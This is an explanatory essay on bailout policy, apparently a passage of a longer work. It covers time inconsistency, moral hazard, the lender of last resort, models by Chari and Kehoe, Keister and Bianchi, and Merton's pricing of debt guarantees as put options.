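# Time inconsistency, moral hazard and constructive ambiguity in bailout commitments

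## What a bailout is and whom it protects

A bailout is public money, a public guarantee or other special treatment that keeps a failing firm going or protects its owners or creditors from losses. Governments have bailed out banks, insurers, mortgage companies and carmakers, and have often promised to stop. In 2010 the United States Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Act's preamble lists among its purposes "to protect the American taxpayer by ending bailouts". Casey and Posner (2016) recount in *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* that a former Treasury Secretary later admitted the Act would not end them.

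Economists attribute such broken promises to time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce before firms choose their risks is no longer the best one to carry out once a firm is failing. Firms that expect a rescue may take more risk, and some authorities have tried to restrain them by staying vague about whom they would save. The theory developed around banks, and most of the evidence comes from them, but it applies to any firm whose collapse a government would find hard to accept. Such firms may eventually include the companies that develop advanced AI.

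Ex ante means before a firm chooses its risks, and ex post means after it fails. A bailout happens ex post. A backstop is public support that is promised, or merely expected, before any failure. Some backstops are set by law, such as the insurance of bank deposits up to $250,000 by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency. An implicit guarantee is a backstop that firms and their lenders count on even though no law or contract states it. Investors in the debt of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies chartered by Congress, counted on one for years before the government rescued both in 2008.

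Casey and Posner, who teach law at the University of Chicago, define a bailout as a government payment, loan or guarantee that lets a firm short of cash pay its creditors, when the firm has no statutory right to the help. This definition excludes deposit insurance. When a bank fails, the FDIC pays depositors what the bank owed them, and hardly anyone objects, because banks have paid premiums for the cover and submitted to rules that limit their risks. It also excludes the Federal Reserve's routine loans to its member banks, which pay interest and accept regulation in return. Cheryl Block, a legal scholar writing in 1992, counted insurance payouts as bailouts. The narrower definition is more helpful for thinking about incentives, because an insurer can charge a risky firm more in advance, while a rescuer who steps in after the firm is in trouble has collected nothing beforehand.

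Casey and Posner defend some bailouts, arguing that no legislature can foresee every contingency and sell insurance against it beforehand. They would consider a bailout good if it cost the government $5 billion and prevented $100 billion of losses to society.

### Illiquidity and insolvency

A firm is illiquid when it cannot find the cash to pay what is due today, and insolvent when its debts exceed the value of everything it owns. Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans to businesses, and owes its depositors and other lenders $92 million. Its assets exceed its debts by $8 million, but if depositors ask for $20 million in one morning, it cannot pay them. A loan for a few months would let it pay, and nobody need lose anything. If instead so many of its borrowers go bankrupt that its loans are worth only $75 million, the bank has $85 million in assets against $92 million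 in debts. Its shareholders have lost everything, its creditors are $7 million short, and lending it more cash can only change who bears that loss.

In a panic, illiquidity and insolvency are hard to tell apart. The bank in the example must sell loans to raise cash when few people have money to buy them. If such loans sell for 80 cents on the dollar, its assets are worth $82 million and it looks insolvent, even though it is solvent at normal prices. Which price is right depends on how long the panic lasts, and that depends partly on what the authorities do.

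In *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort* (1999), Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, lists first the myth that a central bank can generally tell illiquid banks from insolvent ones. He argues that a bank with good collateral (assets that the lender may keep if the borrower does not repay) will normally borrow in the market, since a direct loan from the central bank usually costs more and may hurt its reputation. It turns to the central bank when its good collateral is running out and other banks, doubting its solvency, refuse to lend without collateral. So nearly every applicant is suspected of insolvency, and the central bank does not have time to check whether the suspicion is correct.

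His exception is the unusual case of the Bank of New York, a large dealer in US government bonds. On 20 November 1985 a computer fault left the bank paying for the bonds it bought but unable to collect money for the bonds it sold. The bank was plainly solvent, and other banks held a matching surplus of cash. But no single bank could cover the gap, and arranging a joint loan would have taken too long, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the money overnight.

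Even in hindsight, it can be unclear whether a bank was insolvent or only short of cash. Goodhart and Lastra (2023), in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, think nobody will ever know whether Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, could have stayed solvent with a loan from the Federal Reserve. Under European Union law, the authorities may declare a bank "failing or likely to fail" on either ground, so they need not decide which one applies.

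*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that banks that fail, with or without a run by depositors, almost always have poor fundamentals, such as bad loans. Before deposit insurance, runs commonly brought down insolvent banks but rarely strong ones, which survived through help from other banks, fresh capital, public signals of strength or a temporary halt to withdrawals. A shorter Richmond Fed piece by Correia, Luck and Verner, also titled *Bank Failures*, describes research on more than 5,000 American failures over 160 years that points the same way. Part of the evidence is that creditors of failed banks recovered little, though this is an imperfect measure of earlier insolvency because a hurried liquidation also destroys value. Still, the record weakens the usual defence of a rescue, that the firm is sound and merely short of cash, because this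 is true of many banks in a panic but few of those that go on to fail.

### The lender of last resort and Bagehot's rule

A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to banks in a crisis when nobody else will. According to the handbook chapter *Lender of Last Resort* (2019), academics and central bankers agree that solvent banks should have some way to get cash when the market for loans between banks stops working. Lending to insolvent banks is controversial.

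In *Lombard Street*, his 1873 book on the London money market, Walter Bagehot gave the classic rule for stopping a panic, which is to lend freely, against good collateral, at a high rate of interest. The Bank of England had to lend freely because if it refused someone with good security, the whole market would hear of it within half an hour and take fright. The high rate was "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity" that would protect the reserve by deterring people who wanted cash only as a precaution. Because the Bank lent only against good security, it would lose nothing in the end. As Goodhart points out, Bagehot tested the security rather than the borrower, so the Bank did not have to judge whether an applicant was solvent.

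Later writers often say that Bagehot wanted a "penalty" rate, above the market rate. Goodhart had Bagehot's book searched and found no such demand. Bagehot asked only for a rate higher than the one before the panic, and he would have considered 6 or 7 percent very high. Goodhart and Lastra would go easier still on borrowers, because a bank that publicly pays a punitive rate reveals its weakness, and banks that fear this delay asking for help until it is too late. They propose charging barely more than the interbank rate for the first month, after which the rate would rise by perhaps one percent. The loan would be secret at first, and the central bank would disclose it after a month or two.

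Bagehot also wanted everyone to know the rule in advance, and he complained that the Bank "has never laid down any clear and sound policy on the subject". In the panic of 1866 it had lent £45 million in three months, and its Governor afterwards spoke of a duty to support the banking community. *The Economist* took this to mean that the Bank would do the same again. Mr Hankey, one of the Bank's directors, then denounced the idea that bankers who had tied up their own money could count on the Bank for more, calling it "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached in the monetary or banking world". Bagehot thought this kind of uncertainty made crises more likely and more frightening, whereas later advocates of constructive ambiguity favoured deliberate vagueness about rescues.

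### Owners, lenders, depositors, managers and customers

If a bank repays a rescue loan in full with interest, the public has lost nothing. Other rescues move losses from one group to another. Shareholders own whatever remains after a firm has paid its debts, so they lose first, followed by lenders. Depositors are lenders too, and their money is at risk beyond the insured limit. Managers may lose their jobs, and customers may lose a supplier or, if the firm is a bank, their source of credit.

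On 12 March 2023 the American authorities treated these groups differently. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, had just failed, and the state of New York closed Signature Bank that day. In a joint statement, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) promised depositors at both banks all of their money, including sums above the insured limit. Shareholders and certain unsecured debtholders would not be protected, and senior managers had been removed. Other banks would pay a special charge to cover any loss to the insurance fund from protecting uninsured depositors. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had already ruled out a bailout for owners and investors, saying "We're not going to do that again" (Joseph, *Yellen*). Shareholders were not bailed out, but large depositors were, since they had lent the banks more than the insurance covered and received every dollar back.

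Creditors also gained the most from the rescues of 2008. *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts*, by the MIT economist Deborah Lucas (2019), estimates the direct cost at about $500 billion, or 3.5 percent of America's output in 2009, and identifies the unsecured creditors of financial institutions as the largest direct beneficiaries. Lucas uses fair value, which includes a charge for the risk that taxpayers carried until the firms repaid the money, priced roughly as a private investor would have priced it. Popular accounts leave out that charge and put the cost at nothing because the money was repaid. Lucas (2018) attributes $311 billion of a total of $498 billion to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and $90 billion to the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the rescue fund that Congress set up in 2008.

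Who gains also changes over time. Lucas (2024) writes in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* that existing debt holders and uninsured depositors benefit at the onset of a crisis, because they hold claims that were about to lose value. In normal times the gains go to shareholders, customers and borrowers. Lenders who expect a rescue charge the bank less interest, and the bank keeps part of the saving and passes part on, so a backstop is worth money to a firm even in years without a rescue.

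### Moral hazard and market discipline

Moral hazard is taking more risk, or less care, because someone else will bear part of the loss. The phrase comes from fire insurance. Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traces it to an American underwriting guide first published in 1862, which defined it as "the danger proceeding from motives to destroy property by fire", or to let it burn. Insurers of the time worried about character as much as incentives. Aetna's 1867 guide told agents to ask whether an applicant had good habits, whether anyone had threatened him and whether he had been trying to sell the business. It also warned them never to write a policy that would let the owner profit from a fire. Insurers charged higher premiums for wooden buildings but refused to cover owners they distrusted.

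Economists, beginning with Kenneth Arrow in the 1960s, stopped treating moral hazard as a matter of character and explained it by incentives, since even an honest person may take less care once insured. Baker thinks they have pushed this too far. They assume that money fully compensates for the loss, that the insured person controls whether the loss happens, and that the insurer does no monitoring. These assumptions fit sick patients and injured workers badly. They fit banks better, because shareholders' and lenders' losses are financial and managers choose the loans, although regulators monitor banks and so reduce the effect. In 1802 Henry Thornton, who anticipated most of Bagehot's rule, was already warning that if the Bank of England relieved every distress that rash country banks brought on themselves, it might "encourage their improvidence".

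Market discipline, by contrast, is the restraint that lenders and investors put on a firm by charging more, or withdrawing their money, when it takes risks. Lane (1993), in *Market Discipline*, gives four conditions for it to work on a borrower: open capital markets, good information about the borrower's existing debts, a borrower who responds to market signals, and no expectation of a bailout. Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, separate monitoring, in which investors notice a change in the firm's condition and prices move, from influence, in which managers react to those prices. Earlier research had found plenty of monitoring. Bliss and Flannery looked for influence among 107 American banking groups from 1986 to the late 1990s and found weak and mixed evidence of it. A bailout may remove less discipline than textbooks imply,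 at least in the day-to-day running of a bank, although lenders can still force a firm to act by refusing to renew a loan.

Whom a rescue protects matters because shareholders and lenders have different interests in a firm. Shareholders keep the profit if a gamble pays off, so they may welcome a riskier strategy when the expected return is high enough. Bondholders receive the same interest however well the gamble goes, and care mainly that the firm does not default. Lenders therefore have the stronger reason to limit risk, and a rescue that pays them in full removes that reason, even if the shareholders lose everything. Imposing losses on shareholders and dismissing managers still gives the people who run the firm some reason to avoid risk. Small depositors and ordinary customers seldom have the means to judge a bank's risks, so protecting them does little to weaken discipline.

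### The order of moves

The argument about bailouts turns on who acts when. There are four steps:

1. The authority announces a policy. It may promise a rescue, rule one out or stay vague.
2. Firms choose their risks, and lenders choose whether to lend and at what rate, all of them guessing what the authority will really do.
3. Failure may come, through bad luck, bad choices or both.
4. The authority sees which firms are failing and how far the damage might spread, and decides whether to rescue and whom to spare.

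By the time the authority decides whether to rescue firms, they have already taken their risks. It can only limit the damage, so firms and lenders may not believe an announcement that rules out rescue. Darrell Duffie, a Stanford finance professor whom Goodhart and Lastra quote, concludes that the time to worry about moral hazard is when there is no crisis.

An Act of 1844 limited the notes that the Bank of England could issue, but the government suspended the limit in the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866. By 1873, Bagehot observed, the world relied on the government to suspend it again in the next panic.

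## Why a promise not to rescue is not believed

Suppose the failure of one large firm would cost society 100 billion dollars if the government did nothing, and 40 billion if it bailed the firm out. The 40 billion includes the damage the rescue fails to prevent and the economic waste caused by higher taxes. In any year, the firm has a 2 percent chance of failing if it is careful and a 10 percent chance if it is reckless. Before the firm chooses how to behave, the government announces that it will never rescue the firm.

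The firm can judge this promise by reasoning backwards from the government's last decision. Once the firm is failing, the government loses 100 if it keeps its word and 40 if it rescues the firm, so it rescues the firm. The 2 and 10 percent odds of failure no longer matter, because the failure has already happened. The firm can foresee this, so it ignores the announcement and acts recklessly if that is profitable when somebody else covers the losses.

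Expected cost to society per year, in billions of dollars:

| | Careful firm | Reckless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Government lets it fail | 2 | 10 |
| Government rescues it | 0.8 | 4 |

If the firm believed the promise, the expected cost to society would be 2 a year (2 percent of 100). When the firm expects a bailout, the cost doubles to 4 (10 percent of 40), even though the government makes the cheaper choice when it has to choose. The government cannot resist a rescue because it is cheaper in both columns, and all the harm comes from the firm's move from the left column to the right.

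The promise is worth making only if an expected bailout would raise the chance of failure above 5 percent. At 4 percent, bailouts would cost 1.6 a year, less than keeping the promise would. With the original odds, a rescue that cost less than 20 would be the better policy both ex ante and ex post, and the government would have no reason to carry out one that cost more than 100. Time inconsistency arises only when the cost is between 20 and 100. The lowest cost in the table, 0.8, is possible only if the firm stays careful even though it knows the government would save it. No promise can make the firm do that, but regulation might.

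### Where the idea comes from

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the general form of the argument, using the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know the government will protect the plain once enough houses stand on it, so they build, and the army engineers follow with the levees. A government could adopt a rule of "no flood relief, period", as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* puts it, but the rule would deter building only if people believed it. The example assumes "the absence of a law prohibiting" construction on the plain, so a government that cannot credibly promise to withhold levees may still be able to forbid the houses.

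They call a policy consistent if at every date it is the best choice, given what people have already done and given that later policymakers will choose in the same way. In the flood plain, building the levees is the consistent policy, and the better plan of never building them is inconsistent. The mathematics is short. Let *x* be the risk that the firm chooses first, π the generosity of the rescue that comes later, and *S* the welfare of society. Leaving out anything the firm does after the rescue, the best plan satisfies

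$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi} + \frac{dx}{d\pi}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = 0$$

The first term is the value of a slightly more generous rescue once the firm is in trouble. The second is how much the expectation of that generosity changes the firm's earlier risk, multiplied by the effect of that risk on society. A government that decides ex post sets the first term to zero and ignores the second, because the firm has already chosen its risk, *x*. This does no harm if expectations do not affect the firm's risk, or if that risk does not matter to anyone else.

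Time inconsistency can arise without anyone being greedy or foolish. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, considers it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households that have no conflict with one another. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker also takes the whole future into account at every step. The problem arises because nothing makes a later policymaker consider how people's expectations of his policy shaped their earlier decisions.

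Still, some promises of this sort do hold. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but Kydland and Prescott remark that few people would seriously propose cancelling patents for that reason. Perhaps patents survive because the harm from honouring each one is modest and spread over years, whereas the harm from refusing a bailout comes all at once.

The American economist James Buchanan had described a more personal version in his 1975 essay "The Samaritan's Dilemma". In the economics site ProMarket's account, a Samaritan gives money to a man who could work but does not. She would prefer that he work, and he would if she stopped giving, but until then she would have to watch him go hungry. Buchanan thought that she needed "strategic courage", the willingness to suffer now for a better arrangement later, and that modern people had grown too soft to show it.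 He also thought that institutions could partly replace courage, such as constitutional rules that everyone had agreed to in advance.

In the base example, letting the firm fail costs 60 more than rescuing it. Suppose that one refusal would permanently convince firms that the government will not rescue them, and that one rescue would convince them of the opposite. Refusing would then save 2 a year and take thirty years to recover the 60, so a government that discounts the future at more than about 3.3 percent a year would prefer to rescue the firm. If the same reputation restrains ten such firms, it saves 20 a year, and the government recovers the cost of refusing one of them in three years. But if all ten fail together, refusing costs 600, which again takes thirty years to recover. Refusing is also harder for a government than for the Samaritan in one respect, because much of the suffering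 falls on bystanders who took no risks.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied the problem in the state-owned firms of socialist economies. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980) he described their "soft budget constraint". A firm that lost money could count on a subsidy, a tax exemption or a loan that nobody expected it to repay, so it had little reason to hold down its costs. Kornai attributed much of this to the paternalism of the state.

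Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that the same thing can happen to a lender who wants only profit. In a simplified version of their model, a lender puts 10 into a factory without knowing whether the project is good or poor. A good factory is soon finished and earns a profit. A poor one earns nothing until the lender puts in another 10, after which it brings in 14. The poor factory loses 6 overall, so the lender would never have funded it had he known. But by the time he discovers his mistake, the first 10 is gone, and spending another 10 to get 14 back is profitable. Managers who enjoy running factories know this, so they apply for funding even when their projects are poor.

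Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy was to have many small lenders. A small lender cannot afford the second instalment and must bring in someone else to provide it. The first lender then keeps only part of the return, so he puts less work into supervising the factory, and it earns less. If it would now bring in only 9, nobody refinances it, and managers with poor projects stop applying. The refusal is credible because the lender has become worse at rescuing. Governments have trouble using this remedy because they can nearly always raise the money.

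George Mailath and Loretta Mester applied the idea of time inconsistency to bank closures in 1994. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) cites their work as an early example in banking. A bank chooses how risky its investments will be, and a regulator then decides whether to close it and pay off the depositors. The best policy to announce is not the one the regulator will later want to carry out. The problem therefore affects threats to close a weak bank as well as promises not to spend public money, because the regulator may prefer to let the bank carry on when the time comes.

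### Why anyone would sign up for bankruptcy

If bankruptcy destroys value, it is odd that lenders and managers sign contracts that lead to it. V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe, economists at the University of Minnesota and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, based their theory of bailouts on an explanation for this. They first set out the theory in a draft, *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2009).

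Lenders cannot see how hard the manager they fund works. Suppose a project costs 1 and returns 1.5 if it succeeds and 0.8 if it fails, and the manager's effort makes success more likely. To give her the right incentive, the lenders would have to pay her the whole difference, 0.7, for success and nothing for failure. That would leave them with 0.8 either way, less than they put in. So they pay her less for success, and she works less than would be best.

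Bankruptcy fills part of the gap. A manager who goes through it loses her post, some of her reputation and whatever pleasure she took in the job, and the prospect makes her work harder without costing the lenders any pay. She chooses her effort so that

$$c + B\,H = v'(p)$$

where *c* is her pay for success, *B* is what losing the post would cost her, *H* is the chance of bankruptcy if the project goes badly, and *v′(p)* is the cost to her of making success slightly likelier. Raising *H* has the same effect on her as raising her pay. The price is lost output, because whoever takes over the firm's assets uses them less well. The best contract therefore never bankrupts a successful firm, and among the unsuccessful ones it bankrupts only those with the worst results, where there is least output to lose. Chari and Kehoe prove that some bankruptcy is worthwhile when it wastes little and when effort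 responds strongly to the threat of it. They do not claim that this is always so.

Once the manager has done her work, carrying out the threat is wasteful, and she and the lenders would both gain by renegotiating the contract. If they met only once, they would always do so, and managers, knowing this, would work less. In a repeated version of the model, concern for reputation prevents this. A firm that lets one manager off can never again convince another that it will carry out its threat, so it weighs today's saving against all the effort it would lose later. This is the same calculation as the 60 against 2 a year. Private firms also have a time inconsistency problem, and many of them deal with it by refusing to renegotiate.

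### Why a government is more tempted than a lender

A government deciding whether to bail out firms faces a choice like that of a private lender deciding whether to renegotiate, but Chari and Kehoe argue that the government has more to gain by giving in. In their 2009 draft, the reason is fire sales, in which many firms sell assets in a hurry and drive down the price. A lender who spares one firm takes the price as given, while a government that spares all of them at once knows that the price will recover and help any firm that still has to sell. They conclude that a contract just strong enough to stop private parties from renegotiating is too weak to stop a government bailout.

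Their proof does not support this. Suppose four bankrupt firms each have a machine that is worth 100 under its present manager. To outside buyers, the first machine is worth 90, the second 80, the third 70 and the fourth 60. With all four on sale the price is 60, so each firm thinks it would gain 40 by avoiding bankruptcy, or 160 in all. The government in the draft adds up everybody's consumption, so it compares output of 400 under the present managers with 300 under the buyers. It sees a gain of only 100, because the low price that hurts the sellers benefits the buyers. On these assumptions, the government has less incentive to prevent the bankruptcies than the firms do.

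Fire sales give a government a stronger motive to rescue if low prices themselves cause damage, for instance by making sound banks that hold similar assets look insolvent. That is a reasonable description of a financial panic, but Chari and Kehoe did not build it into the draft. Fire sales can also weaken the case for a rescue. In *Crisis Interventions in Corporate Insolvency*, Antill and Clayton (2024) study a model in which liquidating failed firms frees banks to make new loans, and they find, to their surprise, that larger fire sales strengthen the case for encouraging liquidation.

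The 2013 version relies on the government's power to tax, which is a more secure assumption. In it, only the manager knows exactly how much a firm has produced, and investors can find out only by putting the firm through bankruptcy. The best contract is then ordinary debt, under which the firm owes a fixed payment and goes bankrupt if it cannot make it. Chari and Kehoe consider only contracts that could not be renegotiated to benefit both the manager and the investors. A government can still get them to renegotiate because, unlike any private party, it can tax healthy firms and offer the proceeds to a distressed firm's creditors and manager if they agree to new terms.

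If there is only one period, the government rescues every distressed firm. With many periods, it rescues some and lets others fail, because an unexpectedly large bailout today would lead everyone to expect complete bailouts later. This fits the record better than a theory in which governments always rescue or never do. These partial bailouts still weaken managers' effort and leave society worse off than if the government could have committed in advance.

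### Limits on debt and size

Chari and Kehoe assume that no government can bind itself, whatever laws it passes, and look for rules under which it would not want to intervene. Their 2009 draft proposes capping each firm's size and its debt relative to its value. The cap on debt limits the firm's chance of bankruptcy. *A Proposal to Eliminate the Distortions Caused by Bailouts* (Chari and Kehoe 2016) replaces the cap on size with a Pigouvian tax on size, which charges a firm for the harm its choices do to others. It also recommends a limit on the ratio of debt to equity (the owners' stake).

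When one firm borrows more or grows larger, it adds a little to the losses that would follow a general wave of bankruptcies. This makes the government slightly more likely to step in, and the expectation of help weakens discipline at every firm. No single firm takes this effect into account. Chari and Kehoe call it the debt-size externality, and it remains even if taxpayers pay nothing. They use it to criticise the part of the Dodd-Frank Act that lets a regulator impose losses on a failing firm's unsecured creditors. This power spares taxpayers and makes each firm's lenders bear the cost of that firm's carelessness. But firms still grow too large, and the regulator will write off more debt when more of them get into trouble together, which benefits managers and inside shareholders.

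In the base example, if a limit on debt and size cut the cost of an unassisted failure from 100 to 30 while a bailout still cost 40, the government would let the firm fail. Knowing this, the firm would take care, and the expected cost would be 0.6 a year. Even a weaker limit, which cut the cost of failure to 60, would help. Refusing a bailout would then cost 20 more than granting it but save 2.8 a year, so it would pay for itself in about seven years instead of thirty. However, the limit has to reduce the damage from a failure by more than it reduces the cost of a rescue. If halving a firm's size halves both, the government is as tempted to rescue it as before.

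In the 2013 paper, society does better with the best debt limits than with no regulation, but worse than it would if the government could keep its word, because debt is useful and the limits leave firms with less of it than they would choose. The limits should also be tightest when bankruptcies would waste the most. That can be in recessions or in booms, depending on how Chari and Kehoe specify the shocks to the economy, so the result gives regulators little guidance on when to tighten the limits.

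In *Chari and Kehoe on Bailouts*, the finance economist John Cochrane (2016) raises the more practical objection that Chari and Kehoe do not say what the right ratio of debt to equity is, whether to measure equity at market or book value, or what a bank should do when it reaches the limit. Selling assets may start a fire sale, and banks will protest at the cost of issuing new shares. He would tax debt instead, since a tax has no threshold at which a bank must suddenly act. His objection to the limit is a good one, because banks are most likely to reach it in a crisis, when selling assets does the most damage.

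### Short terms and lobbying

The problem arises even when the government wants only what is best for society, as assumed so far, so electing better people would not solve it. Real politicians also have other reasons to rescue. In the base example, if a minister with four years left in office refuses a bailout, the country bears the extra 60 billion at once, but at most 8 billion of the future savings arrive before she leaves. In Chari and Kehoe's model, a short term of office has the same effect as impatience, and an impatient government gives more bailouts.

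Lobbying can lead to a rescue even when a benevolent government would refuse one. Suppose a failure would cost 30 and a bailout 40, but 20 of the 30 would fall on creditors with friends in the finance ministry. If officials count those creditors' losses twice, the failure appears to cost 50, and they rescue the firm. The creditors know who they are and how much they stand to lose, while the cost of the bailout is spread thinly across many taxpayers. Casey and Posner complain of the "ad hoc, politicized quality" of the American bailouts of 2008 and 2009, though they believe the bailouts helped to end the crisis. Political pressure can also prevent a rescue. Those bailouts were intensely controversial, and a minister who fears angry voters may refuse a rescue that a calmer official would approve.

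Politics also affects the remedy. A debt cap tight enough to keep a benevolent government from intervening may be too loose to restrain one that is influenced by creditors. Firms that would lobby for a bailout in a crisis can also lobby for a looser cap in the years before it, when fewer people are paying attention.

### When a bailout is the better plan

Keister (2010), in *Bailouts and Financial Fragility*, doubts the assumption behind everything above, that society would be better off if the government could bind itself to refuse bailouts. He models a bank whose investors deposit their savings without knowing whether they will need the money early or late. The bank puts the savings into an investment that pays well only if left alone. Sometimes investors panic, and some withdraw money they do not yet need. Neither the bank nor the government can tell such a run from ordinary withdrawals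 until a certain share of investors has withdrawn, and by then those who remain face a loss.

The government has collected taxes to pay for public services. The remaining investors have just become poorer, so moving some of that money to them does more good than harm. A planner who cared only about welfare would include this transfer in the plan from the beginning, as insurance, but would cover only part of the loss because covering all of it would cut services too deeply.

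The expectation of a bailout still does damage in Keister's model. When a bank decides how much to pay to investors who withdraw early, it ought to weigh that payment against what the money would be worth later, in normal times and in a crisis:

$$u'(c_1) = (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{normal}} + q\,\mu_{\text{crisis}}$$

Here *u′(c₁)* is the value of a little more money to an early withdrawer, *q* is the chance of a crisis, and each *μ* is the value of a little more money later. But the bank ignores the last term, because it will receive a larger bailout if it has less left when the crisis comes. It therefore pays early withdrawers too much, which leaves it with less cash and makes a run more likely.

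Forbidding bailouts brings the last term back, but removes the insurance that bailouts provide. Banks then hold more liquid assets than is good for society, and investors who don't withdraw during a run lose more, which gives them a reason to join it. Keister finds that if crises are rare enough, the ban makes people worse off without making banks any safer. In some cases it makes runs possible where none could have happened before. He would allow bailouts and tax banks' short-term debts, and a well-chosen tax achieves the best outcome available in his model. Keister and Narasiman find that this policy works better than restricting bailouts, whether or not panics are sometimes self-fulfilling.

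In *Efficient Bailouts?* (2016), Javier Bianchi of the Minneapolis Fed reaches a similar view by different reasoning and estimates how large a bailout should be. He models firms that face a borrowing limit and cannot easily raise money from shareholders. A financial shock forces them to stop investing, which lowers wages and dividends for years. Households would gain if they all gave the firms money, but no household has a reason to do so alone. The government does it for them by paying off part of every firm's debt and recovering the cost through a payroll tax. When the model is fitted to American data, the best bailout in a crisis averages 5% of GDP. In a crisis like that of 2008, each percentage point of GDP spent raises output by a total of about 1.5 points over the following years.

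In Bianchi's model, the amount of moral hazard depends mainly on who qualifies for help. If the government helps only when the whole economy is in trouble, a small firm cannot bring on its own rescue by borrowing more, so the expectation of a bailout hardly changes its behaviour. If help depends on each firm's own condition, firms borrow much more, and investment in a crisis falls by about 20 percentage points more. Applied to the base example, this means a broad bailout may keep the chance of failure below 5 percent, the level at which a promise to refuse becomes worth making. But Bianchi's firms are identical and tiny. His finding about broad bailouts does not extend to a firm large enough to cause a crisis by itself, because that firm can bring on a general rescue.

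The two sides disagree about whether private contracts already deal with failure as well as possible. Chari and Kehoe assume that they do. Everyone in their model is indifferent to risk, so insurance has no value, and bankruptcy happens exactly as often as needed to keep managers working. Bailouts therefore "introduce inefficiencies where none had existed" (*Bailouts, time inconsistency, and optimal regulation*, 2016). In Keister's model, investors dislike risk and have no private insurance against a run, and in Bianchi's, firms need capital that no household will voluntarily provide. In both cases, a transfer in a crisis supplies something that the market does not. A rescue of creditors who could have borne the loss or insured against it is closer to Chari and Kehoe's model, while help for people caught in a general panic is closer to the other two.

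Both sides want to restrain borrowing beforehand. Chari and Kehoe set the restraint so that the government will not want to rescue anyone, while Keister and Bianchi set it so that a rescue will do little harm to incentives. Bianchi finds that with a tax on debt, the government will later want to carry out its best plan, so the time inconsistency disappears. This corresponds to the 0.8 cell in the table, where the firm is careful and the government rescues it anyway. That outcome is better than even a perfectly credible promise, which costs 2, but it depends on the regulator. If firms evade the rules and their chance of failure rises above 5 percent, the promise would have been better for society. Jeanne and Korinek, in *Macroprudential Regulation versus Mopping Up After the Crash*, generally favour both regulation in advance and support in a crisis. Where firms can evade the regulation, Jeanne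 and Korinek would have the authorities use only monetary stimulus in a crisis and commit to less of it.

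## How an expected bailout changes one firm's risks

A firm's owners decide how much risk to take by weighing what they could gain against what they could lose. Limited liability already caps their losses at the money they put into the firm, because they do not have to pay its remaining debts themselves. Any further losses fall on the lenders, and a guarantee moves those losses to the public.

### A guarantee as a put option

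A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, whatever it is worth at the time. Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, treated a guarantee of a firm's debt as an option of this kind. If a firm owes 95 and its assets turn out to be worth only 75, the guarantor in effect buys the assets for 95 and loses 20. If the assets are worth 95 or more, the guarantor pays nothing. When the debt *D* falls due and the assets are worth *V*,

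$$\text{shareholders receive } \max(V-D,\,0), \qquad \text{the guarantor pays } \max(D-V,\,0)$$

Suppose the firm's assets are worth 100 today and it has 95 of interest-free debt, so the shareholders' stake is 5. The firm can choose a cautious strategy, which is equally likely to raise or lower the value of its assets by 5, or a bold one, which is equally likely to raise or lower it by 25.

| | Swing of 5 | Swing of 25 |
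|---|---|---|
| Assets end at | 95 or 105 | 75 or 125 |
| Shareholders receive | 0 or 10 (average 5) | 0 or 30 (average 15) |
| Lenders receive | 95 | 95 |
| Guarantor pays | 0 | 20 or 0 (average 10) |

The assets are worth 100 on average under both strategies, so the bold one creates no wealth. The shareholders' extra 10 comes entirely from the guarantor. Shareholders would even choose a strategy that destroyed wealth. If the bold strategy left the assets worth 70 or 120, an average of 95, shareholders would still receive 12.5 on average, more than the 5 they get from the cautious strategy.

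The guarantee is worth less to a firm that borrows less. With debts of 80 instead of 95, the bold strategy would cost the guarantor either 5 or nothing, or 2.5 on average. The temptation to choose the bold strategy is greatest when a firm is already insolvent, because its shareholders have nothing left to lose. If the assets had fallen to 92 against debts of 95, the shareholders would receive an average of 1 from the cautious strategy and 11 from the bold one.

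Real assets can end up at any value, not just one of two. Merton's contribution was to put a price on the guarantee in that case, using the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published for options in 1973:

$$G = D\,N(-d_2) - V\,N(-d_1), \qquad d_1=\frac{\ln(V/D)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2=d_1-\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here *G* is the value of the guarantee, *V* is the current value of the assets, *D* is the present value of the debt, *T* is the number of years until the debt is due, and σ is the volatility of the assets, or the typical size of their yearly percentage swings. *N* is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. For assets of 100 and a debt of 95 due in a year, the guarantee is worth about 0.4 when volatility is 5 percent and 7.4 when it is 25 percent. At 25 percent volatility, cutting the debt to 80 reduces the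 guarantee's value to 2.3.

The same method works for any guarantor and any debt. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

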